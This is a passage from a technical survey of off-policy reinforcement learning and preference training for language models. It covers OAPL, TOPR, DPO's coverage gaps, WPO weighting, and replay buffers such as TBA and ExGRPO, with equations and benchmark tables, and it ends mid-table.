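Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, apply the equation to asynchronous training. Their method, OAPL, penalizes distance from the policy that generated the responses and drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\mu$ as the reference, the constant is an average over the generator's own responses, which the learner already has. For a group of $G$ responses, OAPL computes

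$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r_i/\beta},\qquad\mathcal{L}_{\text{OAPL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}-\big(r_i-\hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

Unlike the estimate in trajectory balance, $\hat V$ depends only on the rewards, so it does not change as the learner trains. It lies between the group's average and highest rewards, approaching the average as $\beta$ grows and the highest as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and $\beta=1$, $\hat V$ is 0.36, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.64 and the others have −0.36.

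The estimate is valid only if the same version of the generator produced every response in the group. OAPL therefore discards all stored responses whenever the generator receives new weights. The estimate is reliable mainly because the rewards are 0 or 1. With the unbounded scores of a preference reward model and a small $\beta$, it would have the sampling problem that led to QRPO.

In practice, Ritter and colleagues set $\beta$ separately in the estimate and the loss. For mathematics, they tried 1 and 5 in the estimate and 0.01 and 0.001 in the loss. With 0.01 in the loss, an advantage of 0.64 sets a target log-ratio of 64 for every correct response. A model that solves the problem a quarter of the time can at most quadruple the total probability of its correct responses, so it cannot reach that target. The proof about the minimum assumes a single $\beta$, so it does not cover these settings.

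OAPL nevertheless worked well on competition mathematics with automatically checked answers. Ritter and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, refreshing the generator every 50 updates. Averaged over three runs, OAPL beat GRPO with importance weights on all three test competitions, although GRPO's data was at most one update old. Training also remained stable when the generator was refreshed only every 100 updates. GRPO's responses became less and less varied, while OAPL's did not, which helped OAPL when the model had several attempts at each problem.

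For programming, the team used OAPL to train a 14-billion-parameter model in two rounds, with unit tests as the reward. In each round, the model generated all its responses before training on them, so the data became about 400 updates old. The trained model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same base with a form of GRPO, on 279 LiveCodeBench problems. OAPL used about 200,000 responses and DeepCoder about 650,000. The comparison somewhat favors OAPL, because the team chose the best of four checkpoints by their scores on the same benchmark.

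For preference training, the lack of a penalty for moving away from the starting model is a larger concern. If every round reached its exact optimum, each would multiply the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so ten rounds would have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the $\beta$. This is harmless or even desirable when the reward comes from a correctness check, but with a reward model that the policy can exploit, it steadily weakens the main protection against over-optimization.

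### Different weights for good and bad responses

Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) starts from the ordinary policy gradient instead of the shared equation. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) examine why this gradient fails on old data when rewards are 1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one. Raising the probability of a fixed set of good responses has a limit, because the model can at best reproduce them, but the loss on a bad response keeps falling without bound as $\log\pi_\theta$ goes to minus infinity. This does no harm on fresh data, because the model stops producing a response once it becomes unlikely. In a fixed dataset, the same response appears on every pass, so training keeps lowering its probability.

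TOPR therefore gives good responses their full weight and multiplies bad ones by their importance ratio, capped at 1:

$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[c(y)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad c(y)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }r(x,y)\ge0\\ \min(w,1)&\text{if }r(x,y)<0\end{cases}$$

TOPR cuts a bad response's weight to a tenth of its original value once the response is ten times less likely than it was under the behavior policy. A good response keeps its full weight after the same drop, which helps make it likely again. In the earlier group of four, with response ratios of 1.8, 1.1, 0.3 and 2.8, TOPR's factors are 1, 1, −0.3 and −1. The loss needs the behavior policy's probabilities only for the bad responses.

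Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and MATH with automatically checked answers and no KL penalty. The starting model generated 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and training made one pass over them. The model trained with the ordinary policy gradient improved at first but then produced mostly unusable output. PPO soon stopped improving because most of the data fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better, and TOPR did best, nearly doubling the starting model's accuracy on MATH. Part of the gain on GSM8K came from formatting, since TOPR greatly reduced the number of solutions without a readable final answer.

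Uncapped importance ratios did as well as TOPR's capped ones under the default settings, which also limit the size of each gradient. When that limit was relaxed and 60% of the solutions in the data were incorrect, the uncapped version made the model worse, while TOPR still improved it.

The baseline had a large effect. With rewards of 1 and −1, subtracting a baseline $b$ gives correct solutions a weight of $1-b$ and incorrect ones a weight of $1+b$. If half the solutions are correct, a baseline of 0.8 gives the correct ones 10% of the total weight. Accuracy on both datasets was highest when this share was 10% to 20%. Selecting mostly incorrect solutions for the dataset worked even better. Keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with incorrect ones gave 79.6% accuracy on GSM8K after several rounds, compared with 75.4% for random selection.

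TOPR is stable on data from any source, but its optimum depends on that source. If all rewards are positive, it trains the model to reproduce the data weighted by reward. In the three-response example, a dataset with 10% A, 20% B and 70% C would produce a policy that writes C, the worst response, 52% of the time. A baseline of 2 would prevent this by making TOPR treat C as a bad response. The scores of a preference reward model have no natural zero, so anyone using them with TOPR would have to choose the score above which a response counts as good.

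### When the source still matters

The best policy minimizes each loss built on the shared equation, regardless of where the responses came from. The proofs assume that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data and that the model can represent the best policy, but neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

Suppose the dataset contains A and B but not C. CoPG's loss is zero whenever A is 2.7 times as likely as B. The best policy satisfies this condition, but so does one that produces A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7% and C 90%. That policy's average reward is 1.14, well below the reference policy's 1.83. Trajectory balance with a batch estimate and DPO have the same problem, as in the earlier DPO example from Zeng and colleagues. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* similarly criticizes the original argument for DPO for relying on unstated assumptions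 about coverage.

In the example, a loss with a known constant avoids this problem because it would set A to 70.5% and B to 26.0%, leaving 3.5% for C. Matrenok and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer fixed targets over differences. The protection is weaker for real text, because any dataset covers only a tiny part of the possible responses and the model can still assign the wrong probabilities to the rest.

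The second assumption matters because, when a model cannot satisfy the equation for every response, the loss gives more weight to responses that appear more often. Suppose the model in the example must give B and C equal probability. Its own fresh responses would contain the two equally often, and minimizing the variance would give A 79%, the best possible value for such a model under the KL-penalized objective. With old data, A gets 87% if C appears 3.5 times as often as B, and 68% if B appears 3.5 times as often as C.

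Two methods with the same minimum can also approach it at different speeds. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on MATH with automatically checked answers. When they randomly replaced half of the fresh responses with stored ones, accuracy rose more slowly per update, but the model reached the same reward at the same KL divergence. Noukhovitch and colleagues saw the same pattern with PPO on summaries. In the MATH experiment with half stored responses, AGRO had no clear advantage over the ordinary KL-penalized policy gradient, but it reached a higher peak when all responses came from the starting model. Tang and colleagues still warn that training can become unstable when the data is extremely off-policy.

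The choice of data also affected QRPO's results. With $\beta=0.1$, training on the reference model's own responses worked better than training on a stronger model's, but the best results overall came from the stronger model's responses with $\beta=0.003$. On Magpie-Air, most methods in that comparison did best with the dataset's own responses, which came from a stronger model. On UltraFeedback, whose responses were of lower quality, most did best after the team replaced them with responses from the model about to be trained.

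The equation also takes the reward as given, and Flet-Berliac and colleagues acknowledge that CoPG has no protection against an unreliable reward model beyond the KL penalty. The results for AGRO, OAPL and TOPR all use rewards from automatic checks. The language-model tests of CoPG and the chat tests of QRPO used learned reward models, but the training responses were collected in advance, so these tests do not show how the losses behave when the training data becomes outdated during an asynchronous run.

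## Learning from preference pairs that the current model did not write

DPO's loss does not depend on the probabilities that the original policy assigned to the responses, so a team can train on pairs written by people, older models or a competitor's model. But such pairs may contain little information about the responses that the model being trained tends to write.

### What the pairs leave open

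DPO's loss does not determine the probability of a response missing from the dataset, and the labels give no information about what it should be. Suppose the starting model writes responses A and B 30% of the time each and C 40% of the time. The dataset compares only A and B, and annotators prefer A in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward lead of one point. With $\beta=0.5$, DPO's loss is lowest when A is $e^{1/0.5}\approx7.4$ times as likely as B, whatever the probability of C.

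| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | Reward of C that would make this policy the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.58 | −1 |
| 53% | 7% | 40% | 0.58 | about 0.7 |
| 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.58 | 2 |

If B's reward is set to 0 and A's to 1, each row is correct for some value of C's reward, but the dataset contains no information about that value. Zeng and colleagues note that knowing one response's reward is normally enough to work out the others, but here A's reward determines B's and not C's.

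The change in C's probability therefore depends on the path that training takes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that a gradient step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response is missing from the data. This holds exactly only in special cases. If each response had its own adjustable score, a DPO step would raise A's score by some small $\delta$ and lower B's by the same amount, and the logarithm of C's probability would change by about $-(\pi_\theta(A)-\pi_\theta(B))\,\delta$. C's probability would stay the same only while A and B were equally likely. If the model started with 5% for A, 55% for B and 40% for C, raising the ratio of A's probability to B's by the same factor of 7.4 would raise C to 54%, because B would lose more probability than A gained.

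In a real language model, all responses also share the same weights, so an update on one pair changes the probability of many other texts. Matrenok and colleagues describe how losses based on differences often lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and the lost probability moves to text outside the dataset. This shift can help if the worst responses are lowered the most and that happens to favor better ones. In their runs with very small $\beta$, the model improved rapidly and later degraded sharply.

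Drawing new pairs from the current model limits the drift. If C reached 90%, about 18% of new pairs would compare it with A or B, and the labels would then show whether C should be that likely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a 2024 theorem by Yuda Song and colleagues about the data coverage that offline and online methods need. Offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, meaning roughly that every response the model might come to write has some chance of appearing in the data. Online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, of the responses that a good policy would write.

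Song and colleagues also proposed a compromise, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which applies DPO's loss to old pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new responses, which need no labels. In the example, the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.74, 0.20 and 0.58 for the three rows, so the penalty favors leaving C near its original probability. The penalty stops the drift but provides no information about C's quality.

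Fresh pairs also have limited coverage because they include only what the learner produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* notes. If the model never writes the best answer, only another source can supply it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies how this limit shifts during training, since each update changes the policy that generates the next pairs.

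### Weighting pairs by how likely the model is to write them

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, kept other models' pairs but gave more influence to those that the current model might plausibly have written. They imagine the current model drawing two responses to a prompt and keeping the pair only if the dataset has a label for it. Each labeled pair would then turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) imitates this without generating anything:

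$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=-w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(m)$$

Here $m$ is again the quantity inside the sigmoid of DPO's loss, and $w(x,y)$ is in principle $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.

Raw probabilities would make the weights useless for long texts. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.7, a 200-token response has a probability of about $10^{-31}$, and a 300-token response is about $3\times10^{15}$ times less likely than that. WPO instead uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.7 for both responses. GSPO does the same with importance ratios. As a result, neither method uses the weight given by its derivation.

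The geometric mean still gives low weights to the model's own responses when a prompt allows many wordings. WPO's default version therefore divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that position:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\Big)$$

If the model gives two tokens 50% each, the denominator is 0.5 and either token contributes a factor of 1. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the denominator is 0.82, so the likely token contributes 1.10 and the unlikely one 0.12.

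WPO recomputes the weight as the model changes but treats it as a constant in the gradient. The weight stands for how often a pair would appear, and an ordinary DPO update takes the pairs it receives as given. If the gradient also passed through the weight, the model could reduce its loss by making both responses less likely. Leaving out the denominator, the full gradient would be

$$w_ww_l\Big[-\beta\sigma(-m)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\sigma(m)\Big(\frac{\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}+\frac{\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\Big)\Big]$$

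where $w_w$ and $w_l$ are the two weights. At the start of training, $-\log\sigma(m)$ is 0.69, and with Zhou and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.01, $\beta\sigma(-m)$ is 0.005. For 100-token responses, the unwanted term would push the preferred response down with a strength of 0.0069, more than the 0.005 with which DPO pushes it up.

The main tests compared DPO and WPO on UltraFeedback's 63,000 pairs, which came from other models. For each prompt, a mixed dataset combined five responses from the starting model with one from GPT-4 Turbo, which scored all six. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five training runs.

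| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| DPO, other models' pairs | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| WPO, other models' pairs | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| DPO, mixed pairs | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| WPO, mixed pairs | 42.0% | 45.8% |

WPO improved results in every column, but changing the dataset mattered more than changing the loss. The mixed dataset had different labels as well as different responses, so its advantage does not come only from the model's own text. Removing the denominator lowered WPO's result on Mistral with other models' pairs to 22.0%.

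Zhou and colleagues then applied the weight to only one response in each pair. Weighting only by the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting only by the preferred response usually did worse than plain DPO. So it seems to matter more that the model could have written the rejected response than the preferred one.

### The missing denominator

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that WPO uses the wrong weight. If a source policy $\mu$ wrote the data, the average loss on the current model's pairs is

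$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w,y_l\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{y_w,y_l\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)}\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_l\mid x)}\,\ell\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is DPO's loss on one pair. WPO has the numerators but not the denominators, so it is exact only if the source was equally likely to write every response.

Suppose the source writes A and B 10% of the time each and C 80%, while the current model writes all three equally often. Pairs of A and C are eight times as common in the data as pairs of A and B, but the current model would produce both equally often. WPO gives both kinds of pair the same weight, so the imbalance remains. The ratios remove the imbalance by giving pairs of A and B a weight of 11.1 and pairs of A and C a weight of 1.39. Zhou and colleagues overlook this in their derivation because they draw only from pairs already in the dataset,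 and the source has determined which pairs those are.

Ackermann and colleagues accept WPO's weight as reasonable when the source model's probabilities are unavailable, as they often are for public datasets with responses from many models. Even with a known source, the exact ratios would be very noisy for long responses. Ackermann and colleagues flatten such ratios heavily when they use them to retrain a reward model.

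They also report that WPO consistently improved on DPO, but their figures are mixed. The starting model wrote the pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled them and judged the results against reference responses.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% |
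| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% |

WPO won three of the four summarization comparisons and neither of the two chat comparisons. Only the top row averages over several runs. The pairs came from the starting model, so WPO had less mismatch to correct than with UltraFeedback. The evidence that WPO helps is stronger for pairs from other models.

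### Whether fresh pairs train better models

Much of the early evidence favored training on the model's own responses, including the 2024 comparison by Tang, Guo and colleagues and the later semi-online DPO runs on chat prompts. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues also argued for using them in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). But switching to fresh responses also changes the quality and variety of the training data.

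*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* tested this with two rounds of DPO on three models. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback or from the model at the start of that round. PairRM, a preference model, labeled the pairs from both sources. The results are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of the pairs | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
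| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback, then own responses | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own responses, then UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own responses, then own responses | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 gained more from its own responses than from UltraFeedback in every comparison, and Phi-2 gained more from UltraFeedback. Zephyr's own responses helped it less than UltraFeedback at first, but four times as much after a round of training on UltraFeedback. The paper explains these results by dividing training into two stages. A weak model first needs varied examples to learn what the labeler prefers. Once it is stronger, it needs high-quality examples close to what it can already write.

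Zhou and colleagues found a similar split with WPO. Mistral did slightly better with other models' pairs and Llama 3 with its own, and both did best with a mixture of the two. This pattern did not hold with SLiC-HF, another contrastive loss. Llama 3's score fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when training switched to its own responses after a round on UltraFeedback.

### The two halves of a pair

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the responses directly. For each prompt from UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, a smaller collection of conversations, a 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked five responses from best to worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, changing either the preferred or the rejected response and averaging over three runs. On UltraFeedback, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates, up from 12.7% before training, were:

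| Response that varies | Lowest quality | Second lowest | Second highest | Highest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, with the best response preferred | 36.5% | 34.5% | 34.2% | 33.6% |
| Preferred, with the worst response rejected | 25.8% | 26.7% | 30.9% | 36.5% |

Improving the preferred response added up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one changed the result by at most 2.9. A better preferred response also widens the quality gap within the pair, so Pan and colleagues tested the gap separately. With identical preferred responses, a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

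Their analysis gives a reason. If the preferred and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the chance that $y$ rather than $y'$ is the preferred member of a pair depends only on how $\pi_w/\pi_l$ differs between the two. DPO matches these chances, and its optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

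DPO favors text that is more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones, as measured by the ratio of the two frequencies. If one model wrote all the preferred responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, the ratio would reflect every difference between the two models, including differences in style unrelated to quality. For a response in neither group, the ratio is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined, which is the gap in the three-response example.

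When $\beta$ is small, DPO with fixed preferred responses and new rejected responses from the current model is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses with a mild KL penalty. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ stays near one half, and the gradient term that lowers the probability of the rejected responses averages to zero because the policy itself generated them. In the test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6% and plain fine-tuning 35.8%.

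This may also explain why WPO benefited from rejected responses that the model was likely to write, though neither paper tested that link. When training lowers the probability of text that the model rarely produces, no such cancellation occurs, and probability can shift to unseen responses.

Fine-tuning on the preferred responses is not a general substitute for DPO. When Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B this way, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 18.1% to 23.0% with Magpie-Air data but fell to 9.8% with UltraFeedback data. Both results were far below DPO's on the same datasets.

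Their experiments also show that choosing the best available preferred response does not always give the best result. Before training, they generated six responses per prompt and built pairs either from the best and worst or from two chosen at random. On average, the better of two random responses beats about 67% of the model's responses, and the best of six beats about 86%. Yet for Llama trained with DPO on Magpie-Air, random pairs raised the ArmoRM score from 0.152 to 0.180, while best-and-worst pairs raised it to 0.176.

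Random pairs also scored very slightly higher after an extra round of fine-tuning. Best-against-worst pairs scored higher in the other six comparisons, which covered Mistral on both datasets and Llama on UltraFeedback. After correction for length, however, random pairs scored higher in all four comparisons on Magpie-Air. Most of the differences are small, and the researchers did not repeat the training runs. Random pairs may sometimes do better because they are more varied, or because choosing responses with extreme scores selects ones that the reward model misjudges, but the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

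### Separating source from quality and diversity

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* made the clearest attempt to separate these causes. It trained Zephyr on pairs from a third source, Llama 3, using the same prompts and again labeling the pairs with PairRM. Zephyr had not written UltraFeedback's responses either, but Llama 3's were better and less varied than UltraFeedback's.

| Pairs | Gain in the opening round | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
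|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama 3's responses | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Zephyr's own responses | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

UltraFeedback's diversity is the most likely reason it did better, though a comparison of two datasets cannot rule out other differences between them. Response quality does not explain the result, since UltraFeedback's responses were worse than Llama's. Which model wrote the pairs does not explain it either, since Llama's pairs and Zephyr's own were equally useful in the first round.

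After a round on UltraFeedback, Llama's pairs recovered more than half of the advantage that Zephyr's own pairs had, which is consistent with an effect of quality. The remaining gap of 3.9 points could come from which model wrote the pairs, but it disappears without the length correction, where Llama's pairs scored 37.0% and Zephyr's scored 36.9%.

Pan and colleagues' data suggest that the benefit of using rejected responses from the model itself depends on the quality of the preferred responses. Mixing in 10% of rejected responses from the model itself raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain.

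*CroCo* makes the strongest case that the source of the pairs itself matters. Its multilingual experiments trained EuroLLM, which has 9 billion parameters, on pairs written by the 3-billion-parameter Aya, with the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The gains over the starting model were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. When trained on its own pairs, EuroLLM won in 10 of 14 settings. The paper concludes that the source matters, not the quality. Aya's pairs were good enough to improve Aya, which won in 11 of 14 settings when trained on them, but they may have been too weak to improve a larger model. The comparison did not match the two sources for quality.

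Quality therefore explains the largest differences measured with the source held constant. Diversity probably explains UltraFeedback's early advantage with Zephyr. Using the model's own text seems to add a smaller benefit, which depends on the preferred responses being good.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* proposes a way to choose between the model's own responses and an existing dataset before training. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the model's responses with two from the dataset, and the team trains on whichever source wins more of the preference model's comparisons overall. This method picked the more useful source in 14 of 15 cases across five models trained with DPO. The one error came after Zephyr had trained on its own responses. Zephyr's new responses won 58% of the comparisons, but training on them improved it by 5.5 points, while training on the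 UltraFeedback dataset improved it by 8.5.

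## Storing and replaying earlier responses

A model's earlier responses are usually closer to its current ones than another model's are, and the training system has already generated and scored them. Even so, most systems discard each response after one use instead of keeping it in a replay buffer.

Long-Ji Lin described replay in 1992, and DeepMind's game-playing program DQN made it widely known in 2015. DQN learned to predict the value of each possible move, and it could learn from a stored move whichever policy had chosen it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* finds that such value-based methods remain largely unexplored for language models. Language model training mostly uses policy gradients, which assume responses from the current policy, so replaying older responses introduces the bias and noise of off-policy training.

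### What a buffer stores, picks and drops

A typical entry holds a prompt, a response, its reward, the generator's token probabilities and the version of the model that wrote the response. With GRPO, it may also hold the advantage. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that the learner cannot refresh a stored advantage without generating the whole group of responses again.

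The simplest buffer draws entries at random. Prioritized replay gives entry $i$ a priority $p_i$ and draws it with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_jp_j^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha=0$ means uniform sampling and $\alpha=1$ means sampling in proportion to priority. The priority can be the size of the reward or of the advantage. Suppose one of eight responses to a prompt is correct. Its GRPO advantage is 2.65, and each wrong response has −0.38. With the size of the advantage as priority and $\alpha=0.5$, the buffer draws the correct response 2.65 times as often as any one of the wrong ones. In a group with four correct responses, every advantage has size 1, so the buffer draws all eight equally often.

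Buffers usually drop the oldest entry when they are full, or drop every entry above a certain age. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, instead gradually lower each entry's priority as it ages, because a response can otherwise keep a high priority long after the model has learned from it. They multiply each priority by $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the age in updates and $\tau$ sets the speed of the decay. A response whose original priority is ten times that of a fresh one falls below it after about $2.3\tau$ updates.

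The exponential comes from a bound on the effective sample size of $n$ responses:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}(w)}\le n\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\mu)}$$

Ma and colleagues then assume, as a rule of thumb, that the KL divergence grows by a constant amount per update. They tested eight reasoning and agent tasks. Scores were 46% higher than with on-policy training on questions that required searching for information, and 367% higher on the puzzle game Sokoban. Prioritized replay without the decay consistently lowered performance.

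The learner can draw each batch from a single pool of fresh and stored responses, where old entries may crowd out new ones, or it can keep all the fresh responses and add some stored ones. Yoo and colleagues compared the two methods with a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with checked answers. Average accuracy was 26.7% without replay, and drawing from one pool lowered it to 23.5%.

### Many generators and one shared buffer

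Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA), a system from Bartoldson and colleagues, is the fullest test of replay with a preference reward model. Several generators, each on its own GPU, write responses and score them with the reward model. A single learner trains on a shared buffer using the trajectory balance loss, which works with responses from any source. Every $k$ updates, the generators and the learner pause briefly while the generators add their responses to the buffer and receive the learner's current weights.

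For each prompt in a batch, the learner has probability $m$ of sampling from the responses that arrived at the latest synchronization. Otherwise, it samples from the whole buffer, either uniformly or with a preference for high rewards. It does not always favor high rewards, because training only on the best responses can make the model's output less diverse.

Even the recent responses are somewhat old. Suppose a generator receives version $v$ of the weights. Its responses enter the buffer $k$ updates later, when the learner has reached version $v+k$. They count as recent until the next synchronization, so the last update for which they are recent starts from version $v+2k-1$. Recent responses are therefore $k$ to $2k-1$ updates old. In the summarization runs, $k$ was 10, so they were 10 to 19 updates old. The other rule, which applied to half of the prompts, allowed responses from as far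 back as the start of training.

Those runs used the same TL;DR task, models and gold reward model as the experiments of Noukhovitch and colleagues, and the on-policy baseline figures come from those experiments. Perplexity again measures drift from the supervised model.

| Method, Pythia 410M | Gold win rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| TBA | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| PPO | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Online DPO | 0.85 | 1.13 |
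| RLOO | 0.82 | 1.13 |

TBA matched the best on-policy methods despite using much older data. It led PPO and online DPO by 0.01 on one measure and tied them on the other, and the table gives no error ranges. Bartoldson and colleagues nonetheless say that TBA dominates the on-policy methods.

On four GPUs, TBA trained about five times as fast as asynchronous online DPO, or 3.8 times as fast at 2.8 billion parameters. Part of that speedup comes from shorter training. The timed TBA runs made 256 or 425 updates of 160 summaries each, for a total of about 41,000 or 68,000 summaries, while the baselines used about 131,000. The win rate of 0.86 comes from a longer run with 625 updates and only two generators. TBA could be even faster with a better implementation, because it ran at full 32-bit precision and without an acceleration library that the baselines used.

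The paper also plots the best combinations of win rate and drift for both methods. TBA does much better than asynchronous DPO in this plot, but the comparison favors TBA because the experimenters tuned it and deliberately handicapped DPO. They varied the length of training, the number of generators and the KL schedule for TBA, whereas for DPO they made the data progressively older.

TBA also differs from the baselines in its loss, its KL schedule and its use of 20 responses per prompt, so these results don't isolate the effect of the buffer. A test that varied $m$ with the other settings fixed comes closer, with win rates of 0.67 at $m=0.4$, 0.82 at $m=0.5$ and 0.80 at $m=0.6$. Recent data evidently still matters, even for a loss whose optimum doesn't depend on where the responses come from. But the drop from 0.82 to 0.67 is surprisingly large for such a small change in $m$, and could partly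 reflect variation between runs.

On GSM8K, where answers were checked automatically, TBA worked best with very little replay. The learner drew recent responses for 95% of prompts and synchronized every two updates. TBA averaged 54.6% accuracy over three runs after 82 minutes, which was 1.8 points higher than asynchronous DPO and took about two thirds of the time. In a third task, finding prompts that provoke harmful output, TBA was about seven times as fast as an existing method but used four to eight times as many GPUs.

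### Choosing responses worth repeating

In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied which responses are worth replaying. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with checked answers and found that it learned most from problems it solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. A stronger model then judged the reasoning behind the correct answers. The reasoning it judged sound tended to have lower entropy, meaning Qwen was more certain about each next token.

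A correct answer can come from faulty reasoning, and replaying the response trains the model on that reasoning again. In one case, a model began adding useless blocks of code to its solutions, which researchers traced to high-entropy responses in the buffer. A preference reward model could cause a similar problem by overrating a response, because the learner would then train on that response repeatedly.

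ExGRPO stores only correct responses and removes a problem once the model solves it in all eight attempts. Half of the problems in each batch come from the buffer, where those with a success rate near 50% are more likely to be drawn. For each of them, the learner takes the stored response with the lowest entropy under the current policy and generates seven new ones. GRPO then computes advantages for all eight together, so the stored response gets an up-to-date advantage. ExGRPO also replaces the stored response's token ratios $\rho$ with $\rho/(\rho+0.1)$. A token that has become ten times less likely gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and no token gets a weight above 1.

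Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.3% with on-policy training to 48.3%. When three quarters of the problems came from the buffer, the result was worse than without replay.

ExGRPO weights success rates by a normal curve centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so even a problem solved once in eight attempts gets 93% of the maximum weight. Increasing the standard deviation to 1.5 raised this to 97%, which barely changed the sampling, yet average accuracy fell by more than two points. Variation between runs may therefore be nearly as large as the gain from replay.

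Zhan and colleagues also ran a small test with a preference reward model. They replaced the success rate with the spread of rewards within a group and favored prompts with a moderate spread. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 7,000 chat prompts and scored its responses with a Skywork reward model. ExGRPO averaged 21.7 across one chat benchmark and two instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 20.0 for GRPO, and scored higher on all three. They call the result preliminary.

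Yoo and colleagues choose individual responses by the size of their advantage, which favors rare correct solutions to hard problems and rare mistakes on easy ones. The buffer drops responses after ten updates, and each batch contains one stored response for every two fresh ones. Stored responses keep their original advantages, and only GRPO's clipping corrects for their age.

They compared this method with ordinary GRPO and with two simpler forms of replay, which kept whole groups together and drew each batch from a single pool. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three training runs.

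| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without replay | 11.2% | 15.9% | 27.8% |
| Replay, random groups | 11.3% | 15.8% | 26.9% |
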